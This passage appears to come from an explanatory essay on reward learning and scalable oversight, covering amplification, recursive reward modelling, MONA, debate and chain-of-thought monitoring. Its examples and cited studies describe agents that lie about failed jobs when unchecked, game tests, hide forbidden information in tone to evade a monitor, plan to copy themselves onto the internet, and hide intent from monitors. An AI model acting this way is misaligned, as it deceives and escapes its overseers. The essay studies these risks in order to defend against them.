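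*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studies this mistake. With perfect data, the learner can end up using negative regret as its reward, which here gives 0 for each step of the mopping evening and −2 for sweeping. This is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with each state's value V as its potential. The optimal policy therefore stays the same, which may help explain why a poor model of people's preferences has worked so well in practice.

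The mistake is not always so harmless. Skalse, the first author of the 2022 paper, argues in a 2025 thesis on inferring rewards from behaviour, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that no realistic model of human choice will ever be completely right. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model produces only a slightly wrong reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a small error has the worst possible result. We can picture it as a delivery robot that waits at reception, where a parcel arrives every 100 steps on average. Each step spent holding a parcel gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 100. If the robot always delivers at once, a round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

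Now suppose judges like to see the robot holding a parcel because a delivery usually follows. The reward model learns to give 5 points for each step with a parcel in hand, a twentieth of what a delivery earns. Delivering at once earns 105 points per 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while keeping the parcel forever earns 5 per step. So the robot never delivers anything, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

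Marklund and colleagues prove that standard reward learning can make this error. In their model, people judge a clip by adding the value of its last state to the rewards in the clip. The learner fits one reward per state as if people counted only the rewards. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and together link all the states, the fitted reward equals V plus a constant. In the mop example, the robot was rewarded for changes in value, so it couldn't get more reward by lingering at the cupboard. With a reward equal to V, the robot can keep collecting reward by staying put, because it receives V at every step.

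People can also have preferences that no set of scores would reproduce. In a constructed example with four answers (a, b, c and d) from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), b beats d in 98% of comparisons, d beats c in 94%, and c beats b in 64%. The preferences favour a and b over c and d when averaged on the log-odds scale, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are higher on average for c and d.

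Several recent papers try to improve the model of the judge. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model that counts expected future reward but assumes less knowledge of the environment than regret does. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, because people often judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the usual formula but changes its rationality parameter, which sets how reliably people are assumed to choose the better option. Training normally uses one value for every comparison, but this paper lowers it where bias seems likely, which gives those comparisons less influence.

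Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret, training them to judge by one of these, and changing only the wording of the question. Showing the numbers brought people's choices close to what either model predicts, but it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Training worked about as well in the task people had practised, but when they applied what they had learned to a new task, one of the models no longer had any measurable influence on their choices, possibly because the training had tired them.

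## What does iterated amplification grade?

Human feedback is limited by how well the judge understands what is being judged, and some plans and records are too large or too technical for any one person to understand. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for such tasks, including setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Seeing how a policy affected the economy could take several years, and feedback that slow is of little use for training. Iterated amplification instead gives the judge assistants, which are copies of the model being trained.

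### Training on assisted answers

A person H receives a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the current model X answer these, and H combines their answers into an answer to the original question. X then learns to give the same answer directly, and the next round uses copies of the improved X. In the paper, Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes H and the copies working together.

At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that are simple enough to handle without help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into pieces that X now gets right. X learns to copy these answers too, and the process repeats.

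One of the paper's tasks is like working out where a card ends up after k repetitions of the same shuffle, with k below 64. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so H can work out two repetitions unaided. Once X has learned these, H can work out four by asking X where the card is after two repetitions, and then where a card in that position goes after two more. An odd number takes one extra look-up. Each level doubles the number of repetitions H can work out, so five levels cover every k up to 63.

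To save the person's time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. H′ and the copies of X then generate the training data for X.

The experiments covered five tasks, each with up to 64 elements.

| Task | Example question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where is this card after k shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
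| Chained definitions | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Labelled trees | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first stop, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard sums | What do the values matching 0∗∗1∗∗ add up to? | Replace the first ∗ with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

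A hand-written program played H instead of a person, and it received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends a card. X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers, and with about twice the computation per question. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table. Amplification therefore reduced the expert's effort, though X still trained on a very large number of answers produced by the models.

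Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out that these experiments can't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, because a program did the splitting. They also chose tasks with computable answers so that they could measure success, although they intend the method for tasks that have none. They started with a range of questions that already included every subquestion H would ask. In a realistic application, the designer would have to arrange this.

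### A target to imitate

These experiments used no reward. X saw a question, H′ and copies of X produced an answer, and supervised learning made X more likely to give that answer. This setup doesn't quite match either Turner's or Shah's reason for exempting amplification from the argument against rewards on single observations.

Turner's reason, that amplification bases its updates on policies, is the closer one, because the target comes from a policy, namely the assisted version of X. Imitating a policy can also express a goal that no reward on single histories can. Suppose the assisted overseer tosses a coin to decide whether the office robot should clean the kitchen or the hall, and X chooses the kitchen with probability p. The average training loss is

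−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at p = ½, rises to 1.20 at p = 0.9 and has its only minimum at ½. But imitating an unassisted person who tosses a coin would work just as well, so this advantage comes from the imitation and not from the assistants.

Shah's reason, that the reward can depend on the agent's internal cognition, applies to some later versions of iterated amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one in which the assisted overseer also inspects the model's internals for signs of deception. Hubinger calls the basic method imitative amplification. With unlimited data, model size and training time, it would converge on what Paul Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imaginary tree of people in which each person can pass questions to others, who can do the same. In that limit, X's answers are good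 if the tree's answers are good.

### Recursive reward modelling

According to the 2018 amplification paper, many applications would probably use the assisted overseer to train a reward function instead of supplying answers to copy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues developed this version, called recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A user first trains an agent, A₁, with an ordinary reward model on a task the user can judge alone. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂, which helps judge A₃, and so on.

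"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel each time the agent needs feedback would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is narrower than writing a novel, and an educated person could do most of them. The user combines the reports into a judgement, which is used to train the novelist's reward model.

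This depends on a result being easier to judge than to produce, which Leike and colleagues assume is true of many tasks. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but checking one takes only a moment. A yes-or-no answer is an exception, because checking it can be as hard as working it out. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check.

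The user also has to split the judgement so that the parts cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the plot makes sense, the novelist can write an incoherent one without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues propose having one agent suggest how to split the judgement and another look for aspects the first left out.

### A record of 1,000 steps

Suppose the office manager has a software agent that moves 60 databases to a new server. The job takes 1,000 steps, and each step adds 1,000 lines to the log. At one line per second, reading the log would take about 278 hours. The manager mainly needs the agent to copy each database before deleting the original.

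In one run, the agent copies the payroll database at step 40 and deletes the original at step 700, which is fine. But it deletes the contracts database at step 300 without copying it first, and at step 650 it creates an empty database with the same name on the new server.

Asking assistants whether anything looks wrong at each step would miss this. Deleting old databases and creating new ones are both part of the job, so a thousand assistants could each truthfully say no. The manager instead asks for two lists for each part of the log. C contains the databases copied in that part, and D contains those deleted there with no earlier copy in the same part. To join an earlier part 1 to a later part 2, the manager uses

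C = C₁ ∪ C₂ and D = D₁ ∪ (D₂ − C₁).

The second formula removes from D₂ anything that part 1 has already copied. Payroll therefore leaves D when the manager joins the part containing step 700 to the earlier parts, while contracts stays in D to the end.

The manager can split the log into ten parts of 100 steps, each part into ten parts of 10 steps, and those into single steps. This makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 questions. No question requires reading more than one step or combining more than ten pairs of lists. The copies first learn to report on single steps, then on ten steps at a time, and eventually one copy can judge the entire log.

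The manager now knows about the loss, but the reward model may still receive only the last screen, which lists the databases on the new server. That list includes all 60 names even if the contracts database is empty, so this run gets the same reward as a perfect one.

| | Reward on the last screen | Reward on the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Manager sees only the last screen | The marks miss the loss | The marks still miss the loss, so the model has no reason to penalise it |
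| Manager has assistants who read the log | The marks are right, but the model can't reproduce them | The marks are right, and the model can learn them |

Amplification moves us from the first row to the second, because the overseer learns more about the record. The designer chooses separately whether to move from the left column to the right. The 2018 experiments happened to make that move too, since X received all the facts of a problem while H and H′ looked at only a few at a time. Leike and colleagues also treat the two moves separately. Before they introduce any assistants, they argue that a suitable reward function must exist as long as acceptable behaviour is possible. Their example is a function that gives reward every few steps if the agent's history is in the set of acceptable histories.

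Assistants who read the log still can't detect problems it doesn't record, such as a corrupted file that the copying program reported as copied successfully.

### Approving one action at a time

An assisted overseer can also grade a single action before anyone knows how it will turn out, and Hubinger's overview includes a form of amplification based on such approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested approval without amplification in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

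Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. A MONA agent instead picks the action a that gives the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards don't count. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off several steps later, unless the set-up itself looks useful to the overseer. In the blue-block room, an overseer who saw the robot reach for the paint could withhold approval at that step, and the blue images that followed would not make up for it.

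One of the paper's experiments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, the intended solution has a return of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 25 steps, cheating has a return of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to cheat, but the MONA agent did not.

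The other two experiments trained versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps:

- **Tests and code.** The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, and ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were trivial to pass, and its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code.
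- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as one can without using nationality.

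Both methods used the same rewards, so MONA's advantage came from ignoring later ones. But this works only if the overseer doesn't base its approval on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval, and the hidden signals came back.

Amplification could have the same problem, because a more powerful overseer may predict reward better without noticing how the agent earns it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that estimates how useful an action will be. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, expect a good score and bid up the estimate. The assistants therefore need to report both how likely an action is to succeed and why.

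In principle, short-sighted training needn't make an agent worse. If the approval equals the value an optimal policy could still earn, the MONA agent is optimal too (Theorem C.3). If it equals the value an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert (Theorem C.4). In practice, the agent will miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that checks for each test's input and returns the expected output. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

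Few experiments have tested approval from an imperfect overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that a neural network trained the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. The best run, trained for 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that seldom finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so this result is little evidence of whether learned approval is safe.

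### Tests on harder tasks

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of decomposition with human judges in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries until one covered the entire book. People could judge the results quickly without having read the book. The final summaries made sense, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

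More recent studies have tested whether decomposition helps people judge difficult questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split each question, answer the parts and hand any part where its confidence was below 0.8 to a person. The person answered those parts, and the model combined all the answers. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on reading long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on fact-finding. Each gain was measured on 30 or fewer questions.

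The gain was zero on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split up the conversation's subject matter and never checked whether the AI in it was being deceptive. This is the same mistake as checking whether each step of the log looks wrong.

In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from tasks related to AI safety, such as spotting unsafe plans. They took the most common answer of three people for each question. When Gemini split the questions, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when answering alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This reduced the share of all questions on which people corrected Gemini from 13.2% to about 8%.

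That is a serious problem for amplification, which works only if the person and the copies together do better than one copy. If people adopt the model's answers, X learns to repeat its own mistakes. On one of the datasets, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the assistance. Also, in both studies the model split up the tasks, whereas in amplification the person does this at first. A person who chose the subquestions might defer less.

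Assistance does better in some tests where an assistant looks for mistakes. In debate, a related method, models argue in front of a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve coding and logic problems and a weaker one judge whether each solution was correct. In one condition only the solver argued, defending its answer, and in the other a critic also said whether it agreed. On a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

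In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. In training, accepting wrong solutions rewards bad work. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared several forms of oversight across four games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

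The three 2026 studies measure a single round of assistance, and none trains a model on the results and repeats the process. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and rewards for reasoning steps for agents in real use.

### Can people split up the tasks that matter?

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei argue that splitting a task only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so the task needn't divide into parallel jobs. X doesn't have to solve the task the way H did, and can learn to treat it as a whole. Human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of one model should be easier to coordinate because each is trained only to answer the question it receives.

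Hubinger suggests that some hard problems may need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a more modest objection, that some subquestions may be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. If the main question is whether an AI system is scheming, one subquestion might be how much weight to give a particular experiment, and a wrong answer could invalidate the conclusion. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

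The database example was easy to split because the manager knew exactly which mistake to look for. The question "Was the agent trying to mislead me?" has no equivalent of the two lists. The zero gains on deception suggest that a current model doesn't find one by itself, though people who train for the job might.

### Do small errors add up?

An answer near the top of the tree depends on many answers below it. Suppose H needs two correct subanswers at each level, and X adds an error of its own 1% of the time. If errors are independent and any error makes the result wrong, accuracy is 99% at the first level from the bottom, 97% at the second and 73% at the fifth. The chance that all 1,111 answers about the log are right is only 33% with 99.9% accuracy on each, and 89% with 99.99%.

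The toy experiments did better than this. In the shuffling task, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. The questions had exact answers, and the program playing H made no mistakes. It also returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent, which exposed some errors instead of letting them spread. There are fewer such checks on judgements of a novel's quality.

Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors grow from one agent to the next. They suggest using several agents for each judgement, or training agents to look for one another's mistakes. If three assistants erred independently and each was right 99.9% of the time, their majority would be wrong only about three times in a million. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and different models often do too, as they did when judging agents' runs.

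### Will the assistants tell the truth?

In the database example, a single assistant could hide the loss by leaving contracts off its list of deletions. The manager would combine the lists correctly and still conclude that nothing was wrong. People can be misled in the same way when they rely on one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which a person questions an adviser who sometimes argues for the wrong answer. The adviser caused many of the person's mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

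The 2018 paper contains a partial reply. Each copy trains only to reproduce what H and the other copies would have said, so training gives it no reason to protect another copy. In debate, the assistants have a reason to expose each other. The manager could do something similar by asking a second assistant to compare the databases on the old server before and after each part of the log.

The reply assumes that the model learns to do what it is trained to do. A model with other aims could give the expected answers while it is being watched. Hubinger notes that the overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model learns to imitate, because the overseer can consult the model's previous version. But the model may become stronger than those targets by finding more efficient ways to produce the same answers, and hiding deception may be easier than detecting it. He therefore wants the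 overseer to inspect the model often enough to catch deception when it first appears, before the model learns to hide it.

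## Can a reward grade how the agent thinks?

Suppose the software agent that moves databases sometimes fails at a job and has to tell the manager. The agent gets a reward of 0 if it reports the failure honestly. If it falsely reports success, it gets 1 when the manager doesn't check and −5 when the manager does. The manager always checks payroll jobs, which make up 20% of the failures, and never checks the others.

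| What the agent does after a failure | Payroll jobs | Other jobs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always admits it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always lies | −5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Lies unless the job is payroll | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

An agent that always lies gets less reward than an honest one, as the manager intended. But the agent that gets the most reward lies whenever nobody will check. A harsher penalty makes no difference, because that agent never incurs it.

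The manager wanted to penalize lying, but the reward penalizes only getting caught, because the manager can't mark down lies that nobody notices. One possible solution is to let the reward depend on what happens inside the agent as well as on what it does.

### Byrnes's argument

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. The term covers rewards on single observations or whole histories, as well as reward models that score a chatbot's answer. Exceptions are rare in reinforcement learning textbooks. One is a curiosity reward, given for encountering things that are new to the agent.

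Byrnes claims that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning it acts cooperative while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do great harm, even if it never finds one. He mainly means future AI that learns and plans roughly as he believes the human brain does. He extends the claim to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, which he doesn't think is true of current ones.

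Byrnes argues that no overseer catches every violation, so training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules". The agent then, he argues, generalises from small violations to large ones. In his main example, the agent would like to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power and help with almost any goal. If the agent wants to write a great scientific paper, for instance, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters.

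Training with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, might not remove this problem. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have punished for several escape attempts. The punishment taught him which attempts fail, but he wants to escape as much as before, so he will still leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the front door. In the database example, surprise checks on email jobs might only teach the agent to be honest about email jobs too.

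A reward on the true state would penalise every false report, because the state includes the missing copy. The argument therefore applies only to rewards that fit Byrnes's definition but miss some misbehaviour. Outside a simulator, every reward that fits the definition probably misses some.

### How far does the argument reach?

One commenter on the post objected that overseers don't have to be perfect. They only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. If the manager checks each job with probability q, and the agent can't predict which, a lie earns an average of

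(1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q.

This is negative whenever q is above 1/6, so randomly checking a fifth of all jobs makes honesty the best policy. The commenter added that Byrnes treats the misbehaving AI as perfectly capable and any AI that helps the overseer as flawed.

Byrnes replied that he is asking what the AI would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it. A child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to space, and it's very hard to stop him from wanting that, even though it's easy to keep him out of a rocket.

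Random checks may also remove the wish to lie, depending on how the agent learns. A model-free agent that adjusts its habits according to average reward is pushed away from lying because lies earn −0.2 on average. A model-based agent can learn separately that unchecked lies earn 1 and checked ones −5. It behaves honestly while the checks are random, but lies when it learns that the manager is on holiday. Byrnes has model-based agents in mind, so his argument is weaker for systems that don't plan this way.

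The same commenter pointed out that each reward covers a limited period. Seizing power brings no reward in training if its benefits come only after that period, which is short in current systems. The commenter thought this supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Byrnes answered that his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan, so a planner can look further ahead than its own training history. Another commenter expected the periods to grow to a year or more, because many valuable tasks take that long.

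Training might also produce an agent that seeks reward without scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes schemers from reward-seekers, which in the classic case want a high reward on the current episode. The database agent could lie to get that reward without any long-term plan. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even when it is very unlikely at the start, if the training tasks are diverse enough.

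Chatbots trained on human feedback show no sign of wanting to launch coups. Byrnes thinks this is because that training is weak, since it adds little to a model's abilities and can change the model only slightly before its answers turn into nonsense. The training also grades each answer soon after the model gives it, much as MONA does. Byrnes is more worried about training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, where models have already learned to lie and cheat.

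Byrnes's argument seems sound as a warning about what training rewards, because the third row of the table has the highest score. The stronger claim, "doomed", holds only if the agent finds that row's policy, turns it into a general liking for undetected violations, and extends it to violations far larger than any it has tried. In *Self-dialogue*, a longer version from earlier in 2025, he wrote that the question had long confused him.

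### Closing one's eyes to the spider

Byrnes bases his idea of a better reward on the human brain. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that people can get a reward just by thinking. For example, someone may realise an hour after hearing a confusing remark that it was a compliment, and feel pleased although nothing around them has changed.

He also gives the example of a person who sees a big spider and closes their eyes. They stay uneasy because the brain's penalty responds to the belief that a spider is near as well as to the sight of it. If the brain's reward depended only on what was in view, the person would feel better at once and would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. A penalty like the brain's would respond to the database agent's belief that it had misled the manager, so it would apply even when nobody checked.

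Byrnes thinks human social instincts work this way, which could explain why many people behave decently when nobody is watching. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out.

This is a hypothesis about the brain, not a design for an AI. Byrnes acknowledges that his post doesn't work out how his pessimistic argument fails for rewards on thoughts. Some of these rewards clearly don't help. He believes curiosity rewards, for example, make alignment harder. Another commenter asked whether the same argument applies to any imperfect reward on thoughts, since an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed.

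### An overseer with transparency tools

Hubinger describes having an assisted overseer inspect the model at intervals, as well as a version called relaxed adversarial training, in which the inspection becomes part of the training signal. The overseer uses transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing. The model learns to reduce both its distance from the assisted overseer's answers and the overseer's estimate of the probability that the model will do something catastrophic.

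Inspecting a model periodically may catch deception only after it has appeared, but using the inspection results to train it throughout could steer it away from deception from the start.

Suppose a payroll job has failed. The honest agent and the selective liar both admit it, so their records h are identical. But the liar first had to work out whether anyone would check. Let z be the agent's internal computation and m(z) the tool's reading of it. A reward R(h, m(z)) can then give the two agents different scores.

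It can do so only if the readings differ. In that respect the reading is just another record, and it can fit two different courses of events as any record can. Several things therefore have to be true of the tool:

- **There must be something to find.** If training has given the agent a plain habit of reporting success on email jobs, it may lie without any thought of checks or of misleading anyone.
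- **The reading must track what drives the behaviour.** Honest-looking computation that has no effect on the report is no evidence of honesty.
- **The tool must separate planning a lie from thinking about one.** An agent may consider how the manager could misread a report in order to write it more clearly.
- **The reading must stay accurate while training changes the model.** A tool that works on today's model may fail on one that has spent months earning reward for good readings.

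Hubinger thinks transparency tools could plausibly catch a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal, but he doubts they would catch one that was actively trying to deceive them. He suggests checking instead for myopia, a simpler property that rules out deception. A myopic model, in his sense, picks its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the assisted overseer would say, regardless of the consequences. A model that lies to avoid a penalty is not myopic, because it chooses its answer based on what will happen afterward. This is still a proposal, and it works only if the tools can verify myopia more reliably than they can detect deception.

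The form of amplification also matters, because a model trained to win the overseer's approval has an incentive to fool the overseer. If inspection affects approval, the model also has an incentive to obscure its internals.

### Training against the measure

A penalty on bad readings favours honest thoughts and, equally, dishonest thoughts that the tool can't recognise. Suppose that at the start of training the database agent is honest on 50% of jobs. On 49% it plans to lie if nobody will check, and a monitor can read the plan. On the remaining 1% it makes the same plan in a form the monitor misses. Honesty earns a reward of 0, and the plan to lie earns 0.8 on average. The engineers subtract 2 whenever the monitor flags a job, so a readable plan earns −1.2 on average. Each round of training multiplies each option's probability by e to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities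 to add up to 1.

| | Jobs with a plan to lie | Jobs flagged | Share of these plans that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 49% | 98% |
| Two rounds with the penalty | 16% | 7% | 47% |
| Five rounds with the penalty | 52% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Five rounds without the penalty | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The penalty helps at first, but after five rounds the agent plans to lie slightly more often than it did at the start, and the monitor has almost stopped working. Without the penalty the agent behaves much worse, but the engineers can see this on nearly every job and could respond by changing which jobs the manager checks.

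The outcome depends on the 1%, because the penalty would remove nearly all the lying if the agent could never form a plan that the monitor misses. Hubinger describes the risk as overfitting the oversight signal, which produces models that pass inspection because training has optimised them to pass.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested making graders more pessimistic. A grader would estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its score, so that unfamiliar inputs would score badly until someone investigated them. This might catch plans to lie that look strange, but not ones that resemble ordinary honest reasoning.

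The most accessible evidence of how a language model thinks is its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in this text does not stop most of the misbehaviour and leads models to hide their intent.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI advises against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The advice is part of the guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the guidelines, lists the item as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought".

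This is a recommendation, and OpenAI's training runs may not all follow it. OpenAI describes the guidelines as best practices that it expects to revise. Under them, graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and a separate live monitor should be able to pause a run before it leads to harm.

OpenAI has a practical reason to protect this evidence. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. It also reports that researchers worry this advantage may be fragile. Further scaling or changes in training procedure or data could weaken it, so hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company therefore measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from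 a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

Grading an agent without its reasoning makes the reward less accurate. Sun and colleagues' judges relied heavily on the text of an agent's reasoning and actions. Under OpenAI's rule, a grader would not have the reasoning, so it would sometimes reward a lie that the reasoning would have exposed.

In return, the engineers keep a source of evidence that training has not directly optimised. They can use it to reject a finished model and start again, which Hubinger, following the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, calls a "mulligan". Rejection also favours models that hide their intent, but much more weakly than training does. Suppose 60% of training runs produce an honest model, 38% a deceptive one that the monitor catches and 2% a deceptive one that it misses. If the engineers retrain from scratch until a model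 passes, the chance that they end up with a deceptive model is 2/62, or about 3%.

That figure holds only if each new run is independent of the last. If engineers adjust the training after every failed inspection and keep whatever change makes the next model pass, they are slowly training against the monitor themselves.

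## What does it cost to learn from rewards on whole histories?

Graders are less accurate when they can't see an agent's reasoning. Grading whole records also leaves the learner with less information, because one mark for an evening's work doesn't show which of the robot's actions earned it. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment.

### A search among a million sequences

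Suppose an evening has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 action sequences. The manager wants exactly one of them, and nothing in the office is random. How long the robot takes to find it depends on what the manager reports.

| What the manager reports | Evenings until the robot knows the sequence |
|---|---|
| A point for each right action, step by step | 1 |
| The same points, but only as a total at the end | 20 |
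| One point at the end if all 20 actions were right | About 524,000 on average |
| The same single point, plus a light that goes out at the first wrong action | At most 20 |

If the robot sees the points for each step, it can learn the right actions in one evening, because the other action is right at every step where it earned nothing. If it sees only the total, it can repeat the evening with one action changed. The total goes up if the change was right and down if it was wrong. After 19 such changes, the robot can work out the last action from the totals.

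In the third row, the robot earns the same 0 for an evening with 19 right actions as for an evening with none. It can only try one sequence after another, and finding the right one takes about 1,400 years on average at one attempt per evening. The reward in the fourth row is identical, but the light shows the robot its first wrong action. The robot corrects that action and gets at least one step further the next evening.

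The second and third rows both grade the whole record. The third is so much more expensive because partial success earns nothing.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove noisy versions of these results for offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of records. If each record has one noisy label that equals the sum of its step rewards on average, the number of records needed grows as T⁴/ε², where T is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best return. With a reward for every step, it grows as T³/ε². Ignoring constants, a 20-step task needs about 20 times as many records when each has only one label. Their hardest case has two actions and no randomness in the environment, so the extra factor of T comes entirely from replacing T rewards with one label.

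When a record earns 1 only if every step succeeds, the number grows as 2ᵀ. In the worst case, the expected shortfall after n records is at least

¼(1 − n · 2¹⁻ᵀ).

With 20 steps, 100,000 records still leave a shortfall of at least 0.20, and reducing it to 0.125 takes at least 262,144 records, even though half the records contain the right action at any given step.

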